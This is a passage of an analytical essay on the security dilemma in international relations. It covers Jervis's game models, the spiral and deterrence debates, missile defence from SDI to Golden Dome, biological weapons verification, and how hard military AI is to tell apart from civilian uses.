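The stag hunt is easy to confuse with the prisoner's dilemma, a better-known game that can also end with both sides armed. Raising the value of arming alone from 3 to 5 turns the example into a prisoner's dilemma. Each state now does better by arming whatever the other does, since it gets 5 instead of 4 against a rival that abstains and 2 instead of 0 against a rival that arms. If the states play only once, even perfect trust makes no difference. Jervis points out that a state in this position has an offensive reason to arm as well as a defensive one, and that cooperation becomes possible again if the game is repeated indefinitely.

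When a government says "we would stop if they would", the statement is true with the first set of numbers but false in a single round with the second, because there the government would rather be armed alone. An outsider who sees only that two states are arming can't tell which game they are playing, and the governments themselves may not have thought about it. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author argued that if Britain alone built a railway, it would gain a "defensive advantage", and if Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would be no worse off except for the money. He concluded that Britain should build, without considering that neither country might.

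How much trust a state needs depends heavily on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose an unarmed state could survive fairly well against an armed rival, so that the 0 in the table becomes 1. The state then only needs to be more than half sure that the other will abstain, and our two suspicious states could both abstain. If the 0 becomes −4, because an armed rival could destroy it, the state needs to be more than six-sevenths sure.

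Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself. Austria had strong neighbours on every side, and revolutions abroad could spread to its own peoples. Its chancellor, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of smaller states, in the name of every state's independence. Austria found it much harder than Britain to protect itself without threatening others, though it was not necessarily greedier.

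American advisers had a similar disagreement in late 1949 about whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters said that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". The two groups could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still reached opposite conclusions, because they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second.

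### When safety for one is a threat to others

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on two conditions. The dilemma is worse when offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. It is also worse when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Each condition can hold or not, which gives four possible worlds with different consequences for a state that wants only to keep what it has.

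| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | It has to arm like an aggressor, and may have to attack first. | Its weapons worry others, but moderate forces can keep everyone fairly safe. |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | It can show its peaceful aims by what it buys, but has to watch for a sudden attack. | It can make itself safe without frightening anyone. |

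When attack has the advantage over defence and offensive weapons look like defensive ones, a state's good intentions do very little to reassure its neighbours. Jervis gives the example of the French government in 1799, which wanted to protect the republic and the friendly regimes around it, and believed that only a rapid offensive would do so. France was attacking because it wanted to be left in peace, but this made no difference to its neighbours. The merit premise of the good-guys justification, that we would use the weapon well, gives a rival little comfort in these conditions, because even a well-meaning holder may have to strike first.

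Jervis thought that most periods of history had been milder, because defenders had a real advantage even though offensive and defensive weapons looked alike. An attacker has to cross open ground while the defender shoots from behind cover. But forts rarely stand alone, and the armies and mobile guns that support them can also support an invasion. Observers can learn something about a state's intentions from how much it spends on arms, since a peaceful state can often manage by spending less than its likely enemy. But heavy spending doesn't prove that a state is aggressive, because a badly frightened state will also spend a lot.

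If offensive and defensive weapons differ but offence has the advantage, a peaceful state gets warning of an attack, because an aggressor has to acquire offensive weapons first. The peaceful state can wait to buy its own until it sees rivals buying them. If the advantage is large enough, waiting is no longer safe, because even a state that wants only to keep what it has may decide to attack before it loses the chance. In the safest of the four worlds, where the weapons differ and defence has the advantage, a peaceful state has no reason to buy offensive weapons, so any state that buys them reveals its aggressive aims.

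Governments have sometimes changed these conditions by agreement. At the Washington Naval Conference in 1922, Japan agreed to a navy three-fifths as large as the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could then defend its home waters but not attack far beyond them, and the United States would find it harder to attack Japan because its Pacific bases were exposed. The agreement worked as long as both governments preferred security to expansion, but failed once Japan set out to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

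Nuclear weapons fit the table oddly. Jervis notes that nobody can defend against them, yet the result resembles a world of strong defences, because an attacker would be destroyed in return. If two rivals both have forces that would survive a first strike, neither has to match every missile the other builds. This depends on both governments believing that the ability to retaliate is enough. If officials start to think that having more weapons brings political gains, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war, the competition resumes. The table also assumes that governments can tell what their rivals' weapons are for, which is seldom easy.

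### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two accounts of how rivalries lead to war. In the spiral model, both states want only security. Firmness frightens the other side into arming, which seems to confirm that firmness was necessary. In the deterrence model, one state is an aggressor looking for weakness. It takes restraint as a sign that the other side won't fight, and attacks. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) gives the usual advice for each case. A government should deter a greedy state (the aggressor in Jervis's terms), but it has to consider the security dilemma when it faces an insecure one.

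Suppose a government sends more troops to a disputed border. An aggressor on the other side sees that it would now lose more than it gained by attacking, so it holds back. A frightened state sees what might be preparations for an invasion, so it sends troops of its own and, if offence has the advantage, may attack before the new troops are ready. The same order, given for the same defensive purpose, can have opposite effects depending on what the other side wants. Withdrawing the troops would be just as risky, because it would calm a frightened state but tempt an aggressor.

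A government seldom knows which kind of rival it has, so it has to compare the two possible mistakes. Let $a$ be the chance that the rival is an aggressor, $D$ the cost of being too soft with an aggressor, and $C$ the cost of being too hard on a security seeker. Firmness is the better choice if

$$aD > (1-a)C, \quad \text{that is, } a > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

If the harm from being too soft ($D$) would be nine times the harm from being too hard ($C$), a government breaks even on firmness when it sees a 10 per cent chance that the other state is hostile, and any higher chance favours firmness. Officials who argue for new weapons often reason like this, treating $C$ as the money wasted on unneeded arms. Jervis says that people who don't understand the security dilemma think wasted money is the only harm. If needless firmness can itself start a war, $C$ may be as large as $D$, which would raise the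 break-even point to 50 per cent.

The standard example of a spiral is the outbreak of war in 1914. Prussia had won quick and fairly easy victories under Bismarck, and most European leaders expected the next war to go the same way. They thought the army that mobilised first would have a huge advantage, and each side knew the other thought so. Germany, with enemies to the east and west, planned to defeat France before Russia was ready. When Russia ordered general mobilisation at the end of July, partly to protect Serbia from Austria-Hungary, German leaders treated this as a reason for war. Trench warfare then showed that defenders had the advantage. Jervis argues that if governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than to the enemy's territory. Stephen Van Evera, another American political scientist, argued in a 1984 article that this mistaken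 faith in attack was a main cause of the war.

Historians disagree about whether Germany acted only out of fear in 1914. The Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that its leaders had accepted, and to some extent wanted, a war that would make Germany a world power. He relied partly on a list of sweeping war aims drawn up for the chancellor in September 1914. Gerhard Ritter, his best-known German critic, answered that the government had feared for its position and badly misjudged the risks. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spread responsibility across all the main powers and rejected the search for a single guilty one. The political scientist Keir Lieber argued in 2007 that German generals had expected a long and costly war and had chosen it anyway. If he is right, a mistaken belief in easy conquest can't explain their decision.

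Jervis thinks it is partly misleading to ask whether Germany wanted world power or only to save a weakening ally. When attack seems to have the advantage, war looks like the best way both to expand and to avoid decline, so the two motives lead to the same decision. This is plausible for Berlin in 1914, where officers worried that Russia would soon be too strong to fight. But it also weakens 1914 as evidence for the spiral model, because a government with both motives might have gone to war even if its rivals had reassured it.

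The 1930s are the standard example for the deterrence model, and the dispute about them is narrower, since hardly any historian thinks Hitler wanted only security. Many people in Britain believed that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, which, according to Jervis, was part of why they supposed Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. They also expected the defence to dominate, as it had on the Western Front, so they thought it safe to rearm slowly. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with its borders. Some historians think Neville Chamberlain's government was also buying time to rearm. If so, its concession of Czechoslovak territory at Munich in 1938 was less naive, though it helped Hitler just as much.

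At Munich, the British applied a lesson about 1914 to Hitler, whom it did not fit. After 1945, American leaders often did the reverse and treated any concession as another Munich. A government cannot tell from either episode which model applies to its current rival, and a speaker who mentions only Munich has assumed that the rival is an aggressor.

### Whether there has to be an aggressor

Some realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and the lack of a common government, think the security dilemma explains too little. The American political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that if every state wanted only security, and knew that the others did too, there would be nothing to fear. He compared such a world to one with police but no robbers. In his view, states that want more than they have start most of the trouble, and scholars who leave them out have assumed away the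 main cause of war.

In the payoff example, Schweller is largely right about states that know each other to be security seekers. They have no conflict of interest and should be able to agree not to arm. Canada and the United States, for example, don't race each other. Such states could still both arm if each expected the other to, but talking to each other should solve that.

Glaser replied in 1997 that a state only needs to think the other might be an aggressor. In the example, a security seeker arms if it puts the chance of that above one-third, even if neither state is an aggressor. Jervis also points out that today's leaders can't bind their successors, so a state may trust its neighbor's present government and still arm against the next one. The same limit applies to the merit premise's promise that we will keep using the weapon well.

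Schweller's objection still has force as a claim about history. Napoleon, Hitler and the Japanese leadership of the 1930s all wanted conquest, and it is hard to name a major war that clearly began between two security seekers. The best candidate is the First World War, which is disputed. But states can build dangerous weapons out of fear without ever fighting each other, so the security dilemma may explain arsenals better than it explains wars. In the second half of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both put several warheads on each of their missiles. This made American land-based missiles more vulnerable and increased tension between the two countries. Glaser thinks both would have been safer if neither had done it.

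John Mearsheimer, an American realist, makes a bleaker objection in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Great powers can hurt each other and can never be certain of each other's present or future intentions. He concludes that a state that wants to survive should try to dominate its region, because nothing else offers real safety. On this view, called offensive realism, a great power with peaceful aims behaves much like one that wants conquest, and both will take opportunities to gain power at a rival's expense. If Mearsheimer is right, the merit premise is almost irrelevant to how great powers behave, since even a decent government would seek dominance.

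Glaser belongs to the opposing school, defensive realism. In his 1995 essay "Realists as Optimists" he accepted anarchy and uncertainty but denied that they always lead to competition. Restraint is risky when a government does not know its rival's motives, but so is an arms race, because the state may lose the race or frighten a peaceful rival into becoming dangerous. Sometimes cooperation is safer. His example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to forgo nearly all defences against each other's missiles so that neither had to fear losing its ability to retaliate.

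Mearsheimer is right that no state can be certain about another, but a state doesn't need certainty to abstain. In the example, two-thirds confidence was enough. The required confidence approaches certainty only if being caught unarmed would be a disaster. If the payoff for being caught unarmed were −100 instead of 0, a state would have to be more than 99 per cent sure before abstaining. Offensive realism is therefore most convincing about weapons that would let their first owner destroy or permanently dominate everyone else, and much less convincing when a latecomer can recover.

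The two schools also disagree about whether a state can reveal peaceful motives by changing its military posture. Defensive realists hold that it can, and offensive realists deny it. Montgomery, in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, finds the defensive realists' account incomplete. A peaceful state may be unable to convince its rival without giving up so many weapons that it would be vulnerable if the rival turned out to be an aggressor.

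### A rival that may be both greedy and afraid

The spiral and deterrence models each assume that a rival has one motive. Glaser argued in 2024 that many states, probably including Russia and China, have mixed motives. Such a state would want more than it has even if it felt perfectly safe, and it becomes more aggressive when it feels threatened.

This makes the usual advice for each model dangerous on its own. Restraint might tempt the state to take what it wants, while a stronger deterrent might frighten it and make it harder to deter. Glaser advises governments to keep a strong deterrent against such a state, but to build it, as far as possible, in forms that do not threaten the state's security. He also advises them to try to convince the state that they want only safety, and to remember that it faces a security dilemma too, or they will read its every alarming act as greed. He admits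 that a government may still have to choose between bad options.

Glaser's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Some analysts blame Russian imperial nationalism and Putin's beliefs about Ukrainian history, and others blame NATO's expansion towards Russia's borders. Glaser thinks both contributed. If so, giving up on expansion might have delayed the invasion but would not have prevented it, and admitting Ukraine earlier would have made Russia less secure. NATO promised in 2008 that Ukraine would one day join, and then left it outside. Glaser says this was apparently the worst of both worlds, because it may have alarmed Russia without protecting Ukraine. He acknowledges that his account depends on a judgement about Russian motives that analysts still dispute.

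If only their homelands were at stake, the rivalry between the United States and China should be mild, because an ocean lies between them and both have nuclear forces that can survive an attack. But President Obama moved more American forces to East Asia in response to China's growing military strength, and Chinese leaders saw the move as hostile because they thought the American forces already there were sufficient. Taiwan makes the rivalry worse, because China regards the island as its own territory and describes a possible use of force there as a matter of security. Even weapons that could only repel a landing would threaten China's aims, since they might encourage Taiwan to declare independence and would weaken China's power to coerce it.

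Glaser concludes that the United States has only two options. It can keep strengthening Taiwan's defences and risk a major war, or end its commitment to defend the island and risk an invasion. That seems too strong, since for decades American governments combined arms sales to Taiwan with assurances that they did not support its independence, and there was no war. The assurances addressed China's fear of Taiwanese independence while leaving Taiwan the means to resist. But they could not satisfy China's wish for unification, and they depended on Beijing believing them.

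## Why a weapon rarely shows its owner's purpose

Jervis's four worlds depend partly on distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell defensive weapons or programmes from offensive ones. Even missile shields and vaccine research, which governments describe as protection for their own people, have alarmed rivals, sometimes with good reason.

### How a shield can help an attacker

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Reagan proposed a defence against Soviet missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them, and said that the United States sought neither military superiority nor political advantage (Reagan, 1983, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*). But he conceded a difficulty with defences: "If paired with offensive systems, they can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy."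 His own plan paired the two, because he also promised to keep the nuclear deterrent and modernise America's strategic forces.

Some simple numbers show what worried him. Suppose that a shield can stop 80 warheads, and that the rival has 1,000.

| What happens | Warheads launched at the shield's owner | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | 1,000 | 920 |
| The rival retaliates after losing half its warheads | 500 | 420 |
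| The rival retaliates after losing nine-tenths of them | 100 | 20 |

The shield barely matters if the rival attacks first, because 920 warheads would destroy the country as surely as 1,000. It matters a great deal if its owner attacks first and destroys most of the rival's missiles on the ground, because then only 20 warheads would get through. That would still be a catastrophe, but a leader convinced that war was coming might prefer 20 to 920.

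The rival can do the same sum. Let $N$ be the number of warheads it has, $f$ the share that would survive a first strike, and $K$ the number the shield can stop. If it wants at least $M$ warheads to get through in retaliation, it needs

$$fN - K \geq M, \quad \text{that is, } N \geq \frac{M+K}{f}$$

With $f = 0.1$ and $M = 100$, the rival needs 1,000 warheads if there is no shield and 1,800 if the shield can stop 80. The shield therefore gives the rival a reason to build 800 more, and the shield's owner may well see them as proof of aggression. The rival could instead keep its 1,000 warheads and hide more of them on submarines or trucks, so that 18 per cent survive rather than 10. It could also plan to launch everything at the first warning of an attack, which costs little but makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

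American and Soviet negotiators had this problem in mind when they agreed on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, which the two countries reduced to one site in 1974. The United States briefly used its site to protect missile silos in North Dakota. Defending silos helps a country retaliate, which makes a first strike against it less attractive, whereas defending cities weakens the other side's retaliation. Both governments therefore deliberately left their cities undefended, except for Moscow, where the Soviet Union put its site.

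In 1967, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limits on missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. According to McNamara, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral. By 1983 the two sides had switched positions, with Reagan arguing for missile defences much as Kosygin had and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, objecting much as McNamara had.

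Andropov responded in an interview with Pravda four days after the speech. According to the American embassy's summary, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he accused the United States of wanting missile defences to gain a first-strike capability and leave the Soviet Union unable to strike back. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, finds the same accusation in the Soviet leadership's immediate response. *The strategic offense initiative?* points to another Soviet fear, that the Americans might use parts of the system itself to attack, as "space-strike weapons".

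Reagan had judged Soviet forces in much the same way. In his *Address on Defense and National Security*, published in full by the Los Angeles Times, he promised that "We will never be an aggressor." He then called the Soviet military an offensive force because it had more missiles than deterrence could require and had trained and equipped its armies for surprise attacks. He judged the Soviet Union by what it had built but the United States by what its government intended. Numbers and training are fair evidence, and the Soviet army did plan for rapid offensives in Europe, but Andropov could cite American missiles too.

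Another of Reagan's examples was a 10,000-foot runway that Cubans were building on Grenada, a small Caribbean island. He said Grenada had no air force and asked who the runway was for. The island's government said it was for tourists. American troops invaded that October, and the United States then helped pay to finish the airport, which has handled tourist flights ever since. Soviet bombers could also have landed there, so no one could tell from the runway's length who was right.

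At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan offered to share SDI's defensive technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, pointing out that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. The Center for History and New Media estimates that SDI had cost more than $60 billion by the end of the century without producing an operable system. Podvig concludes that the programme seriously concerned Moscow but did not determine the progress of arms control talks. Soviet planners worried about the programme for years, and in 1983 they could not have known that it would fail.

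### Golden Dome

The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002. A week after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump ordered a new national missile shield, which the government now calls Golden Dome. His executive order, *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025), requires a defence against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", including interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile soon after launch. He justified it partly by citing rivals' new missiles and home defences. Russia has kept interceptors around Moscow since Soviet times.

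Three provisions of the order would worry a Chinese or Russian planner. Trump asked for ways to defeat missile attacks before launch, which would amount to a first strike if no attack were coming. He also asked for interceptors to defeat a "countervalue" attack, meaning one aimed at cities and industry rather than weapons, which is how a country that had just lost most of its missiles would probably retaliate. Finally, he promised to guarantee America's own ability to strike back after an attack, an ability that a large enough American shield would take away from other countries.

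Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin objected to Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme, in a joint statement in Moscow on 8 May 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, they accused Washington of rejecting the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive strategic arms, the idea behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Air University's *PRC Response to Golden Dome* (2025) says they were particularly concerned that the programme would help the United States suppress missiles before launch. It adds that they did not mention their own countries' work on space-based systems.

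They repeated the objection in Beijing a year later. Reuters' *US ‘Golden Dome’ plan is threat to stability, say China and Russia* (2026) quotes them calling the plan "an obvious threat to strategic stability". The leaders also blamed Washington for letting New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expire without a replacement. On the same day, Russia released footage of what it said were troops loading nuclear warheads onto mobile launchers in an exercise. Both governments gain from presenting the United States as the cause of the arms race, but the order does include what they object to.

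The Pentagon is starting with a much smaller system. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that a first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to protect against an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which says the Pentagon refused to brief it, estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that does everything in the order, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

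The orbital interceptors are still prototypes. Twelve companies had passed ground tests by August 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts the first flight tests in 2027, an attempt to destroy a missile in flight in 2029, and any purchases in 2030 at the earliest.

Funding may decide the matter before engineering does. Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence in a July 2025 budget act, including $5.6 billion for the orbital interceptors. In November 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a Republican-led Senate committee had cut deeply into the latest request and thought that relying on special budget bills threatened the programme's success. The same week, the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that work was going ahead with 2026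 money (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

### What a small shield is good for

Supporters of missile defence can reply that the arithmetic of first strikes applies only to large rivals. North Korea probably has a few dozen warheads. If it launched 30 of them, a shield that could stop 80 might stop them all and save hundreds of thousands of lives. The case is even stronger for accidents. The threat of retaliation cannot deter a launch nobody decided on, so an interceptor may be the only thing that helps. According to Trump's order, official American policy between 2002 and 2025 was to defend the homeland only against rogue states and accidental or unauthorised launches.

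This is a good reply, and it also applies to much of Golden Dome's first stage. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* explains that a surprise attack on leaders aims to kill them or cut them off before they can respond. Protecting them should even make war less likely, since an enemy that cannot kill the people who would order retaliation has less to gain by striking first.

A missile shield built against one country can look like a threat to another. The system that the United States began operating in 2004 was meant to stop North Korean missiles, and it had 44 interceptors by the end of 2017. They could do almost nothing against a Russian attack. But China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States when the system began, and if a first strike had destroyed even a few of them, the interceptors might have stopped the rest. China has since built many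 more warheads, with a total of about 600 in early 2025 according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Chinese specialists have named American defences as one reason for the increase, and American officials in turn cite the increase as a reason for a better shield.

A rival also has to plan for what a small shield may become. Its satellites and command network take the longest to build, and once they work, the owner can add interceptors more quickly. Chinese planners who accept Guetlein's account of the system in 2028 may still be preparing for what it could become by 2035. American officials could reduce that fear by accepting a cap on interceptors, as their predecessors did in 1972, but Trump's order doesn't include one.

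### Germ weapons and protection against germs

The purpose of germ research is even harder to judge, because protective work and weapons work can take place in the same building. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, lets members keep dangerous microbes in types and quantities that they can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This exception is necessary because doctors need to study a disease to protect people from it. But it makes a laboratory's legality depend largely on its government's intentions, and the negotiators provided for no inspections to check them.

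The Soviet Union hid much of its illegal biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and did make some medicines. The programme grew greatly after 1972 and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a breach, but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

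Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard* (1999), his memoir of the programme, he wrote that he and his colleagues had believed that the Americans were hiding a programme too and that President Nixon's 1969 decision to end it was a trick. Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme.

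Alibek had a motive to remember it this way, because the belief makes his old job look less shameful. His account is still plausible, because the American army had moved its defensive research to Fort Detrick, the Maryland base where it had once developed weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in 2000 that American agencies had fed Moscow false reports of a secret germ programme. If he is right, the United States helped create the suspicion, although nobody has shown how much it influenced Soviet decisions.

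Both sides had similar suspicions, but the Soviet Union produced germ weapons on a huge scale after promising not to, while no good evidence has appeared that the United States kept an offensive programme after 1969. Alibek's colleagues may have been sincere in their suspicions, but they were wrong, and their government was in breach of the treaty whatever they believed. The Soviet programme also shows how low distinguishability favours a cheat, since a weapons factory can pass for a drug company for years and an honest drug company has trouble proving that it isn't a weapons factory.

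Later American projects raised the same problem on a much smaller scale. On 4 September 2001 The New York Times disclosed three secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without the parts needed to make it work. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. Another Pentagon agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it. The Bush administration said that all three were defensive and fully consistent with the treaty.

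Critics, including some former officials, doubted this, especially about the bomb. The treaty's exception for protective work covers microbes and toxins, but a separate clause with no such exception bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The government's defenders could answer that engineers who build a model to study a threat have not designed it for hostile purposes. Both readings are possible, and the defenders' reading again makes legality depend on intention.

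The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members exchange. That July it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly to keep such work secret, according to officials who spoke to the newspaper. The projects were far smaller than Biopreparat and probably had the purpose their sponsors claimed. But American intelligence would surely have been alarmed to find another country secretly testing model germ bombs, and would not have accepted that country's word that the tests were for defence.

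Governments can also use the uncertainty to make accusations they do not believe. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing germ weapons. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories worked on public health, and Russia produced no convincing evidence. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention met but reached no agreement, and the UN Security Council did not adopt Russia's proposal for an investigation.

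### Why some weapons are easier to limit

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare 24 military technologies, including biotechnology, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They point out that almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have limited some weapons by treaty and not others. They explain the difference by two properties. The first is distinguishability, by which they mean how easy it is to tell military uses from civilian ones, not defence from offence. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

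A technology can be clearly military without being clearly offensive or defensive. Nobody would mistake a missile interceptor for a civilian product, but governments still argue about whether it is defensive.

When distinguishability is low, in Vaynman and Volpe's sense, a government needs a closer look to catch a rival cheating. High integration makes that look dangerous for the rival to allow, because inspectors who come to check one thing will learn about many others. The two properties give four combinations.

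| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Treaties face few technical obstacles. | Warships and combat aircraft. Treaties are possible with little or limited inspection. |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear fuel production. Treaties need intrusive inspection, which states can accept. | Satellites since about 1970, modern biotechnology and cyber weapons. Treaties almost always fail. |

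The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, so American negotiators stopped demanding inspections and the two countries agreed limits.

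A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that they would not use it as a weapon. By then armies and businesses relied on satellites so much that neither side wanted inspectors near them. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as the only treaty in this hardest group, where military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and states don't want inspectors. They regard its lack of verification as a sign of the same problem.

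Other conditions also matter. By 1972, Moscow and Washington both wanted to limit missiles, and a treaty on even an easily recognised weapon will fail if one side expects to win the race. Vaynman and Volpe accept this and claim only that the technology makes agreement easier or harder when other things are equal.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI among the technologies that are hardest to control by treaty, and they expect efforts to control military AI this way to fail. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie entirely in the software, where an outsider cannot see it. AI is also spreading into so many military and commercial activities that a government would fear what inspectors might learn.

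This placement of AI is a forecast, not one of their findings, since AI is not among the 24 technologies. They also left out components and supporting technologies, such as microprocessors and electricity, because states have little reason to limit them, and AI resembles those in some ways. But the two properties describe AI well, and AI systems that governments call defensive are a good test of the placement.

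Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*, quotes Guetlein promising that the Golden Dome missile shield will be "layered, integrated, and automated", and Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, naming AI among the technologies it will use. Neither described exactly what the AI would do. Software that recognises a launch and assigns an interceptor to it would be hard to use for anything except defence. But Trump's order also covers attacks on missiles before launch, which would require software that can find mobile launchers. An attacker planning a first strike would need to find the same launchers. Chinese analysts could photograph every radar and data centre in the system and still not know which of these tasks the software could perform.

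Software security is a more mixed case. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in computer programs. Attackers also have to find a flaw before they can exploit it, so no one can infer a system's purpose from this skill alone. The organisers' conduct is better evidence. They arranged for the finalists to publish their systems for anyone to use, which a government that wanted to hoard flaws for attacks would have had little reason to do, though attackers can use the published systems too.

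The purpose of some military AI is clear from the machine that carries it. Since 1980, American warships have had an automatic gun called Phalanx, which detects incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for a sailor to aim. Its range is too short to attack a distant target, whatever software it runs. Placing military AI in the hardest group therefore fits general-purpose models and the software behind large networks much better than a single gun.

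For technologies in that group, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments agree on rules for behaviour instead of capabilities, but admit that a violation might then be discovered only after the damage. In a small example of such an agreement, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government can follow that rule without revealing any software, but neither can check whether the other does.

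## How people judge their own side's motives and the other side's

People can seldom tell from a weapon what its owner intends to do with it, so they have to guess why a rival is arming. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these guesses since the 1960s and have mostly found that people attribute their own side's arms to the dangers it faces, and a rival's arms to the kind of country the rival is.

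### Mirror images

In 1960 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, talked to strangers in the Soviet Union. They told him that America was the aggressor, that its government exploited and deceived its people, that most Americans did not really support it, that nobody could trust it, and that its policy verged on madness. Americans said the same about the Soviet Union, and in a 1961 article he called the two pictures a mirror image. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph on how Americans and Chinese see each other, quotes his remark that the Russian picture was "curiously similar to our view of them". She finds the same pattern today, since Washington and Beijing each describe the other as expansionist and exploitative.

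Bronfenbrenner also told of some American schoolchildren who saw a photograph of a Russian road lined with young trees. One child thought the trees were there to hide what was going on behind them, and another thought they were planted to make work for prisoners. When their teacher asked why American roads have trees, the children said they gave shade.

Bronfenbrenner took no proper sample, and a Soviet citizen talking to a foreigner in 1960 had good reason to repeat the official line. The two countries' views of each other were also not equally accurate, even where they were similar. The Soviet government jailed its critics and held single-candidate elections, so the charge that the government deceived and exploited its people was much truer of the Soviet Union than of the United States.

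Stuart Oskamp, another American psychologist, ran a more controlled test in 1965. He gave American students descriptions of things that both the United States and the Soviet Union had done, such as placing rocket bases close to the other's borders, and varied which country was named as the actor. The students rated the same acts much more favourably when the actor was the United States.

A student with good grounds for trusting Washington more than Moscow could have rated the same actions differently without bias, because two countries can build the same kind of military base for different purposes. But a loyal Soviet student could have defended the opposite ratings in the same way. Oskamp's experiment shows that people's opinion of a country affects their opinion of what it does, but it can't show whose opinion of the country was right.

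Even modest errors of this kind can make the good-guys justification look far stronger than it is. If building the weapon would permanently prevent the rival from getting it, the builder only has to compare $U$, the expected harm if it alone has the weapon, with $pR$, the expected harm if it abstains. Suppose the true values are $U = 30$, $p = 0.6$ and $R = 50$. Then $pR$ is also 30, so building and abstaining are equally dangerous. Now suppose the builder underestimates its own harm by a quarter and overestimates both $p$ and $R$ by a quarter. It will compare 22.5 with $0.75 \times 62.5$, or about 47, and conclude that abstaining is about twice as dangerous as building. A rival that makes the same three errors will be just as confident that it should build.

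### A belief that no evidence can shake

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, thought the Soviet Union was thoroughly hostile. The political scientist Ole Holsti coded more than 3,500 remarks about the Soviet Union from 434 of Dulles's public statements and documents, recording how hostile, strong and successful Dulles thought the country was, and how good or bad he judged it overall. When Dulles saw less hostility, he usually also saw weakness or failure, and his overall judgement hardly changed.

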